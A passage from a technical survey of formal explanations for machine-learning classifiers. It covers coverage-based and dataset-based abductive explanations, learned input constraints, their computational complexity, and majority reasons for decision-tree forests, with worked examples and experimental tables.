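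- A **minimal** one also contains no feature that could be removed while leaving a basic coverage-based explanation.
- The **preferred** ones are a selection from the minimal ones. Where several have the same coverage, the selection keeps just one.

Coverage settles all the examples so far:

| Decision | Explanation kept | Its coverage | Explanation discarded | Its coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
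| medicine approved for a man | not pregnant | 2 of 3 kinds of patient | man | 1 of 3 |
| "yes" for a pregnant woman | woman | 2 of 3 kinds of person | pregnant | 1 of 3 |
| all ten answers correct | Pass | 638 of 1,024 results | any five correct answers | 32 of 1,024 |
| loan approved for a husband | Male | all men | Husband | husbands only |

The minimal version is necessary because adding an implied condition to an explanation doesn't change its coverage. For example, because AI requires Probability under the university's enrolment rules, {no Logic, AI} and {no Logic, Probability, AI} describe the same graduates. Both are basic coverage-based explanations, but only the first is minimal. Without constraints, the minimal coverage-based explanations are the ordinary AXps.

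An explanation is discarded only if another one covers every case it covers, even if others cover more cases in total. Two explanations account for the technology company shortlisting a graduate who took Probability, AI and KR. {KR} covers four of the nine possible course combinations and {no Logic, AI} covers two, but one of those two doesn't include KR, so {KR} doesn't cover it and both explanations are kept. *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)* (2025) instead looks for the explanation that covers the most input space.

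Wide coverage can conflict with brevity. Of the head-injury patient's two constrained AXps, only the longer one is coverage-based, because it covers everyone under 45 rather than only those under 20. This definition therefore sometimes excludes the shorter explanations that constraints make possible.

The PyXAI library, which explains models made of decision trees, can compute coverage-based explanations. PyXAI's *Coverage Reasons* gives the example of a forest of three trees that accepts a loan applicant who earns over 20,000 dollars or has a permanent job. For an applicant with a permanent job and an income of 33,000, the explanation "income over 30,000" is valid because 30,000 is a threshold in the trees, but it is not coverage-based because "income over 20,000" covers more applicants. On a real credit dataset with a forest of 100 trees, the coverage-based explanation of one decision contains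 473 yes/no conditions. The software merges them into nine readable conditions on 9 of the 14 original features.

Coverage can also remove an explanation that depends on a false rule. Under the separation rule and the husband rule, the separated man has two constrained AXps, {Sex, Relationship} and {Sex, Status}. The false separation rule implies that every man who is not in a family is separated, so {Sex, Status} appears to cover all the men that {Sex, Relationship} covers, and others. The coverage-based definition therefore keeps only {Sex, Status}, which doesn't need the false rule. This protection is unreliable, because if the separation rule is the only constraint, {Sex, Relationship} is the only minimal coverage-based explanation.

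### Why the comparison is expensive

A single counterexample refutes the claim that a set of features guarantees a prediction, and checking a counterexample is quick, so verifying the claim belongs to a class of problems called co-NP. A SAT solver can verify the claim with one query for a counterexample. Such queries may take a long time in the worst case, but solvers often answer them quickly.

Checking that an explanation is coverage-based also involves its rivals, the other sets of the instance's values that might cover more. Every rival with wider coverage must have a counterexample. The question therefore has the form "for every rival, does there exist an input such that…?", which switches from "for all" to "there exists". The polynomial hierarchy sorts such questions into levels by the number of switches. Cooper and Amgoud prove that the coverage check is complete for $\Pi_2^P$, a class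 on the second level, which means that it is as hard as any problem in that class. A SAT solver answers questions on the first level, so unless the hierarchy collapses, which few researchers expect, no compact translation turns the coverage check into a single SAT question.

Their algorithm for finding an explanation shows where the work arises:

1. Start with the whole instance as the explanation $E$.
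2. List all the instance's values that $E$ and the constraints force. A rival that covers everything $E$ covers can contain only these values.
3. Search the subsets of this list for one that guarantees the prediction and covers an input that $E$ does not.
4. If there is one, make it the new $E$ and go back to step 2. Otherwise, $E$ is a coverage-based explanation.

The list of forced values gets shorter each time, so there are at most as many rounds as features. Step 3 takes the most computation. A list of 20 forced values has more than a million subsets, each of which could require calls to the SAT solver. The search can skip many of them, because if a set fails to guarantee the prediction, all its subsets fail too. Without constraints, $E$ forces only its own values, and the algorithm is the usual procedure of dropping features one at a time.

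Making the result minimal takes comparatively little computation. For each feature, the reasoner uses two SAT calls to check whether the remaining features still guarantee the prediction and keep the same coverage.

A constrained AXp needs only one SAT call per feature, so the extra comparison makes the worst case much harder. Ignatiev and colleagues note that computing the shortest explanation (the shortest prime implicant) is also hard for the second level of the hierarchy. These are worst-case results over all classifiers and constraints, and Cooper and Amgoud report no experiments showing how often the worst case occurs. PyXAI uses a greedy algorithm that goes through the features in a set order, so in the loan example the order determines whether it returns the income or the permanent job. To save time, Cooper and Amgoud check only the rows of a dataset, which makes every version easy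 to compute but weakens the guarantee.

### Seven properties of a good explanation method

Cooper and Amgoud compare the definitions by seven properties that they consider desirable:

- **Success:** every allowed instance has at least one explanation.
- **Non-triviality:** no explanation is empty.
- **Irreducibility:** removing any feature from an explanation destroys its guarantee.
- **Coherence:** explanations of two different predictions never apply to the same allowed input.
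- **Consistency:** no explanation violates a constraint.
- **Independence:** no explanation of a decision implies another one of the same decision, unless each implies the other.
- **Non-equivalence:** no two explanations of a decision have the same coverage.

A classifier of mammals illustrates coherence between explanations. If the explanation for classifying a mouse as a mammal is that it feeds its young on milk, and the explanation for classifying an eagle as a non-mammal is that it lays eggs, then at least one explanation must be wrong, because a platypus does both.

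All the definitions that cover the whole set of allowed inputs satisfy success, non-triviality, coherence and consistency. They differ on the other three properties:

| Explanation | Irreducibility | Independence | Non-equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AXp | yes | no | yes |
| Constrained AXp | yes | no | no |
| Basic coverage-based | no | yes | no |
| Minimal coverage-based | yes | yes | no |
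| Preferred coverage-based | yes | yes | yes |

Ordinary AXps satisfy non-equivalence only because Cooper and Amgoud compare their coverage over the whole feature space. Suppose a model predicts yes if $A$ or $B$ is true, and the two features agree in every allowed input. When both are true, $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ are ordinary AXps that cover the same allowed inputs.

Preferred coverage-based explanations are the only ones with all seven properties. However, none of these properties prevents an explanation from naming features that the model does not use, which was the fault in Cooper and Amgoud's first example.

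### When coverage cannot find the feature the model reads

Comparing coverage removes a feature the model does not use only if the condition on that feature is narrower than the condition the model uses. In their appendix, Cooper and Amgoud consider a constraint that two features $A$ and $B$ are always equal. When both are true and the prediction depends on them, {A}, {B} and {A, B} have the same coverage, so all three are basic coverage-based explanations. The first two are minimal, and the preferred version keeps one of them, which can be either.

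If the model uses only $A$, the preferred version may therefore return {B}. Suppose the lender's records contain a title, Mr or Ms, that always matches the applicant's sex. The model still uses only Sex, but "because the title is Mr" is now as good an explanation as "because the applicant is male". The minimal version lists both explanations. The preferred version removes one as a duplicate, but its definition does not ensure that it removes the one based on the title.

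Learned constraints can make two features interchangeable by coincidence, because a small dataset may have no row where one holds without the other. Rules learned from the six census records, for example, would make Female and Wife interchangeable.

The failure is worse if the model in the exam example never reads Pass, and instead counts the correct answers and accepts anyone with at least five. This model makes the same predictions for all possible candidates as the model that reads only Pass. Coverage depends only on the constraints, and the guarantee depends only on predictions for allowed inputs, so both models have the same explanations. The only coverage-based explanation for a candidate with ten correct answers is again {Pass}, which this model does not read. The definition discards the 252 explanations that name features the model reads.

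No better definition of coverage could solve this problem, because the problem follows from Gorji and Rubin's principle that classifiers which agree on all possible inputs should have the same explanations. If one model uses only $A$, another uses only $B$, and the two features always agree, then the models must have identical explanations under this principle. But if explanations could name only the features each model uses, the first model would need {A} and the second {B}, so no definition can meet both requirements.

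### Faithful to the model or to the data

Researchers have had a similar dispute about Shapley values, the scores on which SHAP is based. Suppose a model returns the value of $A$, the features $A$ and $B$ are always equal, and both are 1 for half the population and 0 for the rest. For a person with the value 1, the scores of $A$ and $B$ must add up to 0.5, the difference between that person's prediction of 1 and the average prediction of 0.5.

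One method varies the two features independently, even though this creates people for whom they disagree. Fixing $B$ then has no effect on the prediction, so $A$ gets the full 0.5 and $B$ gets zero. The other method considers only realistic people. Knowing $B$ then determines the prediction as well as knowing $A$ does, so each feature gets 0.25. The first method is faithful to the model, like ordinary AXps, and the second is faithful to the data, like constrained AXps. However, a constrained AXp names either $A$ or $B$ alone instead of splitting the credit between them.

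Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between methods that are faithful to the model and conditional methods depends on the application. They found that one performed better for credit risk and the other for biological discovery. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) notes that methods faithful to the model evaluate it on combinations of feature values that never arise in practice, while conditional methods inherit errors from the estimate of how the features depend on one another. Constrained explanations similarly inherit errors from learned rules that are false.

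For formal explanations, too, the choice depends on what the reader wants to know. A developer who needs to find out why a model uses Sex should get an explanation that names Sex and not Title. A regulator may instead want an explanation that names a feature the model does not use. Suppose the lender deletes Sex from the model's inputs, and the model learns to refuse everyone with the title Ms. The explanation "because the applicant is female" would accurately describe how the model treats women, even though the model does not read Sex. A reader could dismiss the explanation {Ms} as a technicality.

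An explanation can be limited to features the model uses without the computationally demanding comparison of coverages. Gorji and Rubin's proof implies that the procedure can first compute an ordinary AXp and then try to drop more features from it with the constraints in force. The resulting constrained AXp contains only features the model uses, because ordinary AXps contain no others. The procedure needs at most two SAT calls per feature. It returns {Male} for the approved husband and five correct answers for the model that counts answers.

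This method misses the constrained AXps that aren't contained in any ordinary one, such as the head-injury explanation with "under 20". It also doesn't remove duplicates. If the lender's model approved anyone who is male or a husband, {Husband} would be an ordinary AXp and the procedure could still return it, even though the model's test for husbands doesn't change the decision for any possible applicant. Coverage would give the more informative answer, {Male}.

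## Checking explanations against a dataset instead of the feature space

The strictest input constraint a dataset can support allows only the dataset's own rows. Cooper and Amgoud propose it to avoid computationally demanding proofs over a large feature space. Explanations are then fast to compute for any model, but they may not hold for inputs outside the dataset, and explanations of different predictions can contradict each other.

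### A guarantee over six rows

Let $\mathcal{T}$ be a sample of inputs together with the classifier's prediction for each. A dataset-based AXp is a set $X$ of features such that

$$\forall x \in \mathcal{T}: \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in X} (x_i = v_i)\Big] \rightarrow \kappa(x) = c$$

and that loses this guarantee if any feature is removed. The only change from the ordinary definition is that $\mathcal{T}$ replaces the feature space $\mathbb{F}$.

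Cooper and Amgoud give an example with four yes/no features. The classifier outputs 1 if features 1 and 2 are both true, or if features 3 and 4 are both true. The sample contains 6 of the 16 possible inputs:

| Row | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
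| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The ordinary AXps for row 5 are {1, 2} and {3, 4}. On the sample, {3, 4} is still an AXp, but {1} replaces {1, 2}, because feature 1 is true only in rows 5 and 6 and the classifier outputs 1 for both. Over the whole feature space, {1} does not guarantee an output of 1, because the classifier outputs 0 for three of the eight inputs in which feature 1 is true, such as (1, 0, 0, 0). Feature 2 is false in all three, and the sample has no row in which feature 1 is true and feature 2 is false.

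We find the dataset-based CXps by comparing row 5 with the rows that have the other prediction. Row 2 differs from it in features 1 and 3, and row 3 in features 1 and 4, so the CXps are {1, 3} and {1, 4}. Row 1 differs in all three of these features, so it adds no new CXp. Feature 1 belongs to both CXps, so by duality it is an AXp by itself. The full feature space has two more CXps, {2, 3} and {2, 4}, which cannot be found from these rows.

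The CXps found in the sample are reliable. Mencía, Béjar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model-Agnostic Explanations by Consensus* that changing the features in a dataset-based CXp can also flip the prediction in the full feature space, since the row that revealed it is a counterexample there too. More rows may reveal a smaller set of changes but cannot invalidate the original set. Missing rows can therefore make a "why" explanation false, but not a "why not" explanation.

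### Fast explanations of any model

To check an explanation, a program compares it with every row, which takes time proportional to $mn$ for $m$ rows and $n$ features. To find one, the program drops features one at a time and repeats the check for each, which takes time proportional to $mn^2$. With 10,000 rows and 50 yes/no features, a check takes about 500,000 comparisons and a search about 25 million, while the feature space has more than $10^{15}$ inputs. Even when the program also compares the coverage of explanations, the search takes time proportional to at most $m^2n^2$.

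The program needs only the model's predictions, so nobody has to translate the model for a solver. This suits models that are too large for a solver and models that their owners keep secret. Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez note in *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* (2025) that access to a model's details may reveal sensitive information.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) lists not only the training data as a possible sample, but also the samples that LIME, SHAP and Anchor generate. These generated samples can contain impossible inputs, so only real records ensure that explanations rest on realistic cases.

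Finding the shortest explanation remains hard even on a sample. Lefebre-Lobaina, Martinez and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Precise and Efficient Model-Agnostic Explanations*, propose a search method called CovAXp that usually comes close. They explained random forests trained on 35 datasets, using up to 10,000 training rows as the sample:

| Method | Average features | Average time | Rows with other predictions excluded |
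|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 4.16 | 62 s | 96% |
| CovAXp | 2.48 | 0.11 s | 100% |
| Shortest explanation (SAT solver) | 2.36 | 1.36 s | 100% |

The 100 per cent figures follow from the definition, and the comparison did not test the explanations on rows outside the sample. Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues call dataset-based AXps "optimistic". These explanations are short partly because the sample lacks some counterexamples.

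Yu and colleagues found that 70 to 74 per cent of Anchor's explanations are correct under learned rules. Here, 256 of 322 Anchor explanations matched at least one row with a different prediction. Rules learned from the same rows could not exclude these counterexamples, because every row satisfies the rules. At most 66 of the 322 explanations, about a fifth, could therefore be correct under such rules. Yu and colleagues used different models and datasets, but their high scores evidently do not hold everywhere.

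### Numerical features and groups of similar inputs

Exact matching works badly for numbers. If only one applicant in a dataset earns 33,217 dollars, that income is a dataset-based AXp for her prediction, just as an identification number would be. Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues divide numbers into bands before computing explanations. As an alternative, they describe treating two values as equal if they differ by less than a chosen amount.

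*Abductive Explanations for Groups of Similar Samples*, an undated and anonymous conference submission, builds such tolerances into proofs over the whole feature space. Its motivating example is a diagnosis explained partly by a blood pressure of 140.0. An ordinary AXp does not cover a patient with 140.1, although the difference could be a measurement error. The proposed explanation guarantees the prediction as long as each listed feature stays within a set distance of its original value, whatever values the other features take.

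To explain a group of inputs with the same prediction, the method explains their average and sets the permitted distance for each feature to a multiple of its standard deviation in the group. A neural network verifier then checks the guarantee. These explanations cannot contradict one another because the proof covers every input. However, the verifier needs full access to the model.

A group explanation may also fail to cover every member of the group. In an example with three images of handwritten digits, the permitted distance from the group's average is 0.3 standard deviations. Whenever a feature varies within a group, at least one member is further than that from the average. The explanation therefore leaves out at least one image unless all three have exactly the same value for every pixel it lists.

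### Explanations that contradict each other

Unlike ordinary AXps, dataset-based AXps are not coherent, because explanations of different predictions can apply to the same input as long as no row in the dataset matches both. If a dataset contains mice and eagles but no platypus, "feeds its young on milk" can count as an explanation for "mammal" and "lays eggs" as one for "non-mammal", although a platypus does both.

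Cooper and Amgoud's appendix has a similar example about used cars. The three cars with powerful engines are white or blue, and the model classifies them as expensive. The only red car has a medium engine, and the model classifies it as not expensive. "High power" explains the prediction "expensive" and "red" explains "not expensive", but a powerful red car would match both explanations.

Some explanations contradict each other only on impossible inputs. *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui, 2024) uses a dataset of 101 zoo animals with 16 features. "Gives milk" explains why an antelope is a mammal, and "has feathers" explains why a crow is a bird. Only a feathered animal that gives milk would match both explanations, and an input constraint could exclude it. Amgoud and colleagues suggest, as future work, using constraints to resolve conflicts.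 But a correct constraint would not exclude a platypus or a powerful red car, because both exist.

They also prove that no method can always return an explanation, leave out every unnecessary feature and avoid all contradictions. Three rows with two yes/no features are enough to show this:

| Row | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | A |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | B |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | C |

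The only dataset-based AXp for row 1 is "feature 2 is true", and the only one for row 2 is "feature 1 is true". The input (1, 1), which is not in the dataset, satisfies both.

### What it costs to avoid contradictions

*Leveraging Argumentation for Generating Robust Sample-based Explanations* (2023) offers a choice between methods that always return an explanation and methods that never contradict themselves. Amgoud and colleagues achieve both by letting explanations include unnecessary features. Returning the whole instance every time is a trivial solution, and they propose two better ones.

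An explanation is *irrefutable* if no possible dataset-based explanation of another prediction contradicts it. Such explanations can be very long. One for the antelope lists 14 of the 16 features, and removing any of them would allow a contradiction.

A *surrogate* explanation comes from a decision tree that reproduces the classifier's prediction for every row. The program computes ordinary AXps of the tree over the whole feature space, so the explanations cannot contradict each other. The antelope's explanation is again "gives milk", while the crow's becomes "has feathers and does not give milk". These explanations are short, but they are guaranteed only for the tree, because the original classifier may treat unseen animals differently.

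Mencía and colleagues prove that a dataset-based explanation is certain to be true of the original classifier only if the sample contains every input that matches it, all with the same prediction. If one matching input were missing, a classifier could agree with every row and still give a different prediction for the missing input. For row 5 of Cooper and Amgoud's example, the explanation {1, 2, 4} is certain because rows 5 and 6 are the only inputs that match it. The explanation {1, 2} is also true, but the six rows are not enough to prove it.

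Explanations of this kind never contradict each other, and new rows cannot invalidate them. They are also long, because leaving out $k$ yes/no features requires at least $2^k$ matching rows. For a chess dataset with 3,196 positions and 36 features, an explanation could therefore leave out at most 11 features. The shortest explanation of a position had 33.7 features on average. On a car dataset whose 1,728 rows cover the entire feature space, the average was 2.1.

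A short explanation from an incomplete dataset thus always depends on an assumption about the inputs that are missing.

### The dataset as the limit of learned rules

Learned rules are one such assumption. Rules with no exceptions in the dataset hold for every row, so the allowed inputs always include the whole dataset. The number of other inputs allowed depends on the length of the rules.

If a program kept every rule that has no exceptions in the dataset, whatever its length, the rules would allow only the inputs in the dataset. For example, (0, 1, 1, 1) is missing from Cooper and Amgoud's sample. The rule "if feature 1 is false and features 2 and 3 are true, then feature 4 is false" excludes only that input, so no row breaks it. A rule like this exists for every missing input. Requiring at least one row to meet a rule's conditions, as the MaxSAT method does, would not change this, because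 some version of the rule, possibly a shorter one, always has such a row. Constrained AXps would then be the same as dataset-based AXps and would have the same contradictions.

A limit on rule length prevents this. If a program keeps all rules with up to $k$ conditions, an input is allowed exactly when every combination of $k+1$ of its values occurs in some row. For the six-row sample, this gives the following numbers:

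| Longest rule | Inputs allowed |
|---|---|
| no rules | 16 |
| 1 condition | 7 |
| 2 conditions | 7 |
| 3 conditions | 6 |

The seventh input is (0, 1, 1, 1). Any three of its values occur together in some row, but no row contains all four. Allowing this input prevents a false explanation of row 3. On the dataset alone, "feature 1 is false and feature 2 is true" guarantees the prediction 0, but (0, 1, 1, 1) also meets this condition, and the classifier outputs 1 for it.

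The limit doesn't remove every coincidence. The false explanation {1} for row 5 remains even with the shortest rules, because "if feature 1 is true, then feature 2 is true" has only one condition and no exceptions in the sample.

Rules with up to five conditions, Yu and colleagues' usual limit, can restrict inputs very strictly. In their six-feature toy census example, a complete set of such rules would allow only the six printed records. With 14 features, a complete set would allow an input only if all 3,003 combinations of six of its values occurred in the data. Their program may not return every rule, so its constraints could be looser.

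The right limit depends on the amount of data. Suppose the $m$ rows and one new record are random draws from the same population, and there are $N$ possible rules. The new record breaks a learned rule only if it is that rule's sole exception among all $m+1$ records. Each rule has at most one sole exception, so at most $N$ of the records can be one. Since any of the records could equally well have been the new one, the chance that it breaks a learned rule is at most

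$$\frac{N}{m+1}$$

For 20 yes/no features, there are 760 different rules with one condition, counting equivalent rules once. With 10,000 rows, on average at most 7.6 per cent of new records would break one. Allowing two conditions raises the number of rules to 9,880 and the bound to 98.8 per cent. With up to five conditions there are about 3.1 million rules, and bringing the bound down to 5 per cent would take about 61 million rows.

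The actual share may be far below the bound, and counting the unseen rows that satisfy every rule would give it for each length limit. A higher limit makes AXps shorter but excludes more real people from the guarantee. Cooper and Amgoud plan to learn only constraints that involve few features, to keep the computation feasible. A small dataset would be a reason to do the same even with unlimited computing power.

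## Domain theories and association rules for decision trees and forests

Models made of decision trees imply some input constraints even if nobody writes or learns any. A tree tests yes/no conditions on an input, such as "the applicant is over 25" and "the applicant is over 60", and the result of one test can determine the result of another. A proof that treats the conditions as unrelated has to cover applicants who are over 60 but not over 25. A research group at the University of Artois in France adds the missing constraints, which it calls a domain theory, and has recently extended them with rules mined from data.

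### Linked questions

*Deriving Provably Correct Explanations for Decision Trees* (Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues, 2024) describes inputs by whether they satisfy each of the tree's conditions, instead of by their original features. In the paper's example, a bank lends to anyone who earns at least 40,000 dollars, or at least 30,000 if they have repaid an earlier loan. Alice earns 45,000 and has repaid a loan. With the original features, her only AXp is {income = 45,000}, which doesn't apply to anyone who earns slightly more. With the tree's conditions, she has two AXps, {income at least 40,000} and {income at least 30,000, loan repaid}. These cover many more people and show where the thresholds are.

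However, the questions are linked. Exceeding a higher threshold implies exceeding a lower one, and a categorical feature can take only one value at a time. Explanations that ignore these links can contain redundant conditions. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (Takemura, Otani and Inoue, 2026) gives an example in which the explanation of a forest's decision lists both $x_1 \leq 2$ and $x_1 \leq 3$, although the first implies the second.

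CXps can become impossible. PyXAI's *Theories*, a page of the library's documentation, has an applicant who earns 18,000 dollars and has never repaid a loan. The model grants a loan to people who earn at least 30,000, or at least 20,000 if they have repaid one. Without constraints, the library's shortest CXp changes only the answer to "at least 30,000?", which describes someone who earns over 30,000 but under 20,000. With constraints, it finds two CXps:

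- Raise the income to at least 30,000.
- Raise the income to at least 20,000 and repay a loan.

Each changes two answers. The impossible CXp changed only one, so a search for the shortest CXp missed the second option.

PyXAI generates these constraints automatically, but only if the user declares which features are numerical, categorical or binary. The constraints follow from arithmetic and from the way software encodes categories, so they are much safer than learned rules, but they don't guarantee short explanations. For example, the documentation describes a forest of 100 trees for credit card applications that uses 1,378 different tests on 14 features. The explanation of one decision contains the results of 16 tests, which the library merges into statements about 13 of the 14 features.

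The guarantee also depends on correct software. In 2025, Huang, Izza and colleagues reported bugs in PyXAI. The PyXAI team's reply includes examples involving the tie-breaking rule and the contrastive explanations of forests and boosted trees. According to PyXAI's *Release Notes*, version 1.1.1 addresses the reported bugs.

### Which constraints keep the computation fast

Finding one AXp of a decision tree is normally easy. The program frees one answer at a time and checks whether the input could now reach a leaf with a different prediction. Only one path leads to each leaf, so the program just compares that path with the answers still fixed.

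With constraints, an algorithm that explains a decision tree must also check that some allowed input can follow a given path. If the constraints can have any form, that check is as hard as the general SAT problem. Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues prove that finding an AXp is then NP-hard even for a tree with a single question.

The difficulty depends on the form of the constraints:

| Task for a decision tree | No constraints | Two-part clauses | Other tractable constraints | Any constraints |
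|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find one AXp | fast | fast | fast | hard |
| Find a shortest AXp | hard | hard | hard | hard |
| List all AXps | infeasible | infeasible | infeasible | infeasible |
| Find one CXp | fast | fast | fast | hard |
| Find a shortest CXp | fast | fast | hard | hard |
| List all CXps | fast | fast | infeasible | infeasible |

"Fast" means the time grows polynomially with problem size. "Hard" means no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP, which few researchers expect. "Infeasible" means provably no such algorithm exists, because the list itself can be exponentially long. Constraints are tractable if a program can quickly decide whether a given clause follows from them. The third column covers such constraints in general, so particular ones may be easier.

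Numerical thresholds produce two-part clauses, such as "not over 60, or over 25". Categories also produce two-part clauses, such as "not red, or not green", as long as values missing from the dataset remain possible. This assumption is sensible for shirt colours but not for traffic lights, which need the additional clause "red, yellow or green".

This extra clause can greatly increase the number of CXps. Suppose ten features must all change value for the prediction to change, and each has three known values. If values outside these three are possible, there is one CXp, in which every feature changes to something else. Otherwise, each feature must take one of its two remaining known values, which gives $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ equally short CXps.

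Learned rules with one condition, such as "if Husband, then Married", are also two-part clauses, so adding them leaves all the tasks in the table as easy as before. Rules with two conditions are three-part clauses, which are enough to express any SAT problem, and this is another reason to prefer short rules. But this is a worst-case result, and Yu and colleagues' solver handled rules with five conditions quickly. Comparing the coverage of explanations, as Cooper and Amgoud propose, is harder still for classifiers in general.

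### A forest that grants loans

A random forest is a set of decision trees that decides by majority vote. In their 2025 work on association rules, Audemard and colleagues use a forest of three trees that decides who gets a loan of 100,000 dollars:

| Tree | Votes for the loan if the applicant is |
|---|---|
| 1 | over 25 but not over 60, with an income over 30,000; or over 60 with a permanent job |
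| 2 | in a temporary job with an income over 50,000 |
| 3 | over 25 with a permanent job; or without a permanent job but with an income over 50,000 |

The built-in constraints are that anyone over 60 is also over 25, that an income over 50,000 is also over 30,000, and that nobody has two employment statuses at once.

A 33-year-old with a permanent job and an income of 52,000 gets the loan, because trees 1 and 3 vote for it. One of this applicant's AXps shrinks as constraints are added:

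| Constraints | Explanation |
|---|---|
| None | over 25, not over 60, income over 30,000, income over 50,000 |
| Built-in | over 25, not over 60, income over 50,000 |
| Built-in and one mined rule | over 25, not over 60 |

Without constraints, the explanation needs both income conditions, because tree 1 splits income at 30,000 and tree 3 at 50,000. The built-in constraints make the 30,000 condition redundant. The mined rule "if age is over 25 and not over 60, then income is over 50,000" makes the 50,000 condition redundant too.

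The first reduction is safe, but the second depends on a rule that is obviously false outside a small or unusual dataset. For example, an unemployed 40-year-old with an income of 20,000 matches the last explanation, but all three trees vote against the loan. Audemard and colleagues suggest that users keep only the rules they trust.

### Majority reasons

Explaining a forest is harder than explaining a tree, because the trees' votes interact. Even without constraints, checking whether a set of conditions guarantees a forest's prediction is co-NP-complete. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations*, therefore proposed a simpler kind of explanation, the majority reason. For a forest with $m$ trees, it is a set $t$ of the instance's answers such that

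$$\big|\{\,i : t \text{ guarantees that tree } i \text{ votes for the prediction}\,\}\big| > \frac{m}{2}$$

and that no longer meets this requirement if any answer is removed. More than half the trees must vote for the prediction whatever the other answers are, so the forest's prediction is certain.

The reverse doesn't hold, because a prediction can be certain even if no particular majority of trees is. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues use a forest of three trees that recognises *Cattleya* orchids by four features: fragrant flowers, large flowers, one or two leaves, and sympodial growth (new shoots grow from the base of old ones). For a plant with all four features, {fragrant, sympodial} is an AXp. These two features guarantee only the second tree's vote. The first tree votes against if the plant has one or two leaves but no large flowers, and the third votes against if it has large flowers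 but a different number of leaves. No plant can meet both conditions, so at least two trees always vote for *Cattleya*.

Audemard, Marquis and colleagues (2026) explain in their lecture slides, *PyXAI*, that a majority reason treats each tree separately. It therefore does not account for the fact that these two votes are incompatible. The plant's majority reasons all contain three features. In the worst case, every majority reason can have arbitrarily many more features than any AXp.

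Majority reasons are fast to compute. The program drops one answer at a time and checks each tree separately, which takes time proportional to the number of answers times the size of the forest. The result depends on the order in which the program drops answers, so it can try many orders and keep the shortest reason.

In experiments on 15 datasets, majority reasons were usually slightly shorter than AXps, even though every majority reason contains an AXp. This is probably because the researchers kept the shortest majority reason from 50 random orders but computed only one AXp. With ten minutes per instance, the program found a shortest AXp for only 10 instances, all from one dataset.

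Ordinary AXps of forests are not always slow to compute. Takemura and colleagues tested PyXAI on 20 datasets, using forests of 100 trees with depth at most six. PyXAI found both an AXp and a majority reason for every instance within 100 seconds. The case for majority reasons is stronger when trees are deeper or a program needs many explanations.

### What unit propagation misses

Mined rules remove the speed advantage of majority reasons, because checking even a single tree becomes co-NP-complete if the rules can have any form. Audemard and colleagues restore that advantage with unit propagation, a weaker form of reasoning. The program applies a clause only when all but one of its parts are known to be false, and concludes that the remaining part is true. It repeats this until nothing new follows.

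For the loan applicant, it starts from the answers "over 25" and "not over 60". The mined rule then implies an income over 50,000, and a built-in constraint implies that the income is also over 30,000. These facts rule out every path to a refusal in trees 1 and 3, so the two starting answers are a majority reason.

Unit propagation reaches only correct conclusions if the rules are true, but it misses some because it does not work through alternative cases separately. Suppose the mined rules are "if over 25, then income over 30,000" and "if not over 25, then income over 30,000". Everyone must then earn over 30,000, but unit propagation cannot conclude this unless the applicant's age is given. The explanation may therefore keep an income condition that full logical inference would drop.

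The way the program checks a tree causes a further loss. For each path to a refusal, it looks for a single known fact that blocks the path. Tree 3 refuses people who have no permanent job and earn at most 50,000. If, by a mined rule, everyone without a permanent job earns over 50,000, nobody can follow that path. But if neither the applicant's job nor their income is known, no single fact blocks it, so the check fails. The program could instead assume that an applicant follows the path and use unit propagation to look for a contradiction. This would find the contradiction immediately, but it would need a separate run for each path.

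Audemard and colleagues don't measure how many reductions they miss. They suggest converting the constraints into a form that allows fast full inference, although this form could be very large. With unit propagation, computing one explanation took less than a second on average, even with 100,000 rules.

### Results on 13 datasets

To measure the effect of mined rules, Audemard and colleagues split each of 13 datasets ten times into 70 per cent training and 30 per cent test data. On each split, they trained a single tree and a forest of 100 trees, without limiting their depth. They mined rules of size 2 and 3, which probably means one or two conditions and a conclusion, and kept only those that at least one training row supported and none contradicted.

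They picked up to 100 rows from each test set and discarded those that broke a mined rule. For each remaining row, they computed majority reasons in 100 random orders and kept the shortest, first with only the built-in constraints and then with the mined rules added. For a single tree without mined rules, a majority reason is an AXp. The table gives the results with up to 100,000 rules. "Cut" is the average reduction in explanation length, and "rows" is the share of the remaining rows whose explanation became shorter.

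| Dataset | Size | Questions (forest / tree) | Forest: cut | Forest: rows | Tree: cut | Tree: rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrowhead 0 vs 1 | 146 | 612 / 7 | 29.8% | 100% | 17.6% | 43.2% |
| arrowhead 0 vs 2 | 146 | 341 / 5 | 72.8% | 100% | 11.1% | 26.8% |
| arrowhead 1 vs 2 | 130 | 593 / 7 | 55.7% | 100% | 13.3% | 28.7% |
| australian | 690 | 1,300 / 48 | 3.7% | 43.9% | 21.2% | 72.9% |
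| balance | 576 | 28 / 19 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| biodegradation | 1,055 | 4,320 / 77 | 37.4% | 99.6% | 38.7% | 85.5% |
| breast-tumor | 286 | 112 / 39 | 19.6% | 92.0% | 17.1% | 65.3% |
| cleveland | 303 | 551 / 27 | 0.6% | 19.1% | 4.3% | 24.7% |
| cnae | 1,080 | 76 / 46 | 96.7% | 100% | 71.1% | 95.4% |
| compas | 6,172 | 68 / 49 | 7.4% | 37.4% | 3.8% | 19.1% |
| contraceptive | 1,473 | 109 / 75 | 1.6% | 22.5% | 4.9% | 27.7% |
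| divorce | 170 | 83 / 2 | 82.6% | 100% | 19.5% | 33.3% |
| german | 1,000 | 407 / 34 | 0.8% | 28.3% | 5.4% | 20.6% |

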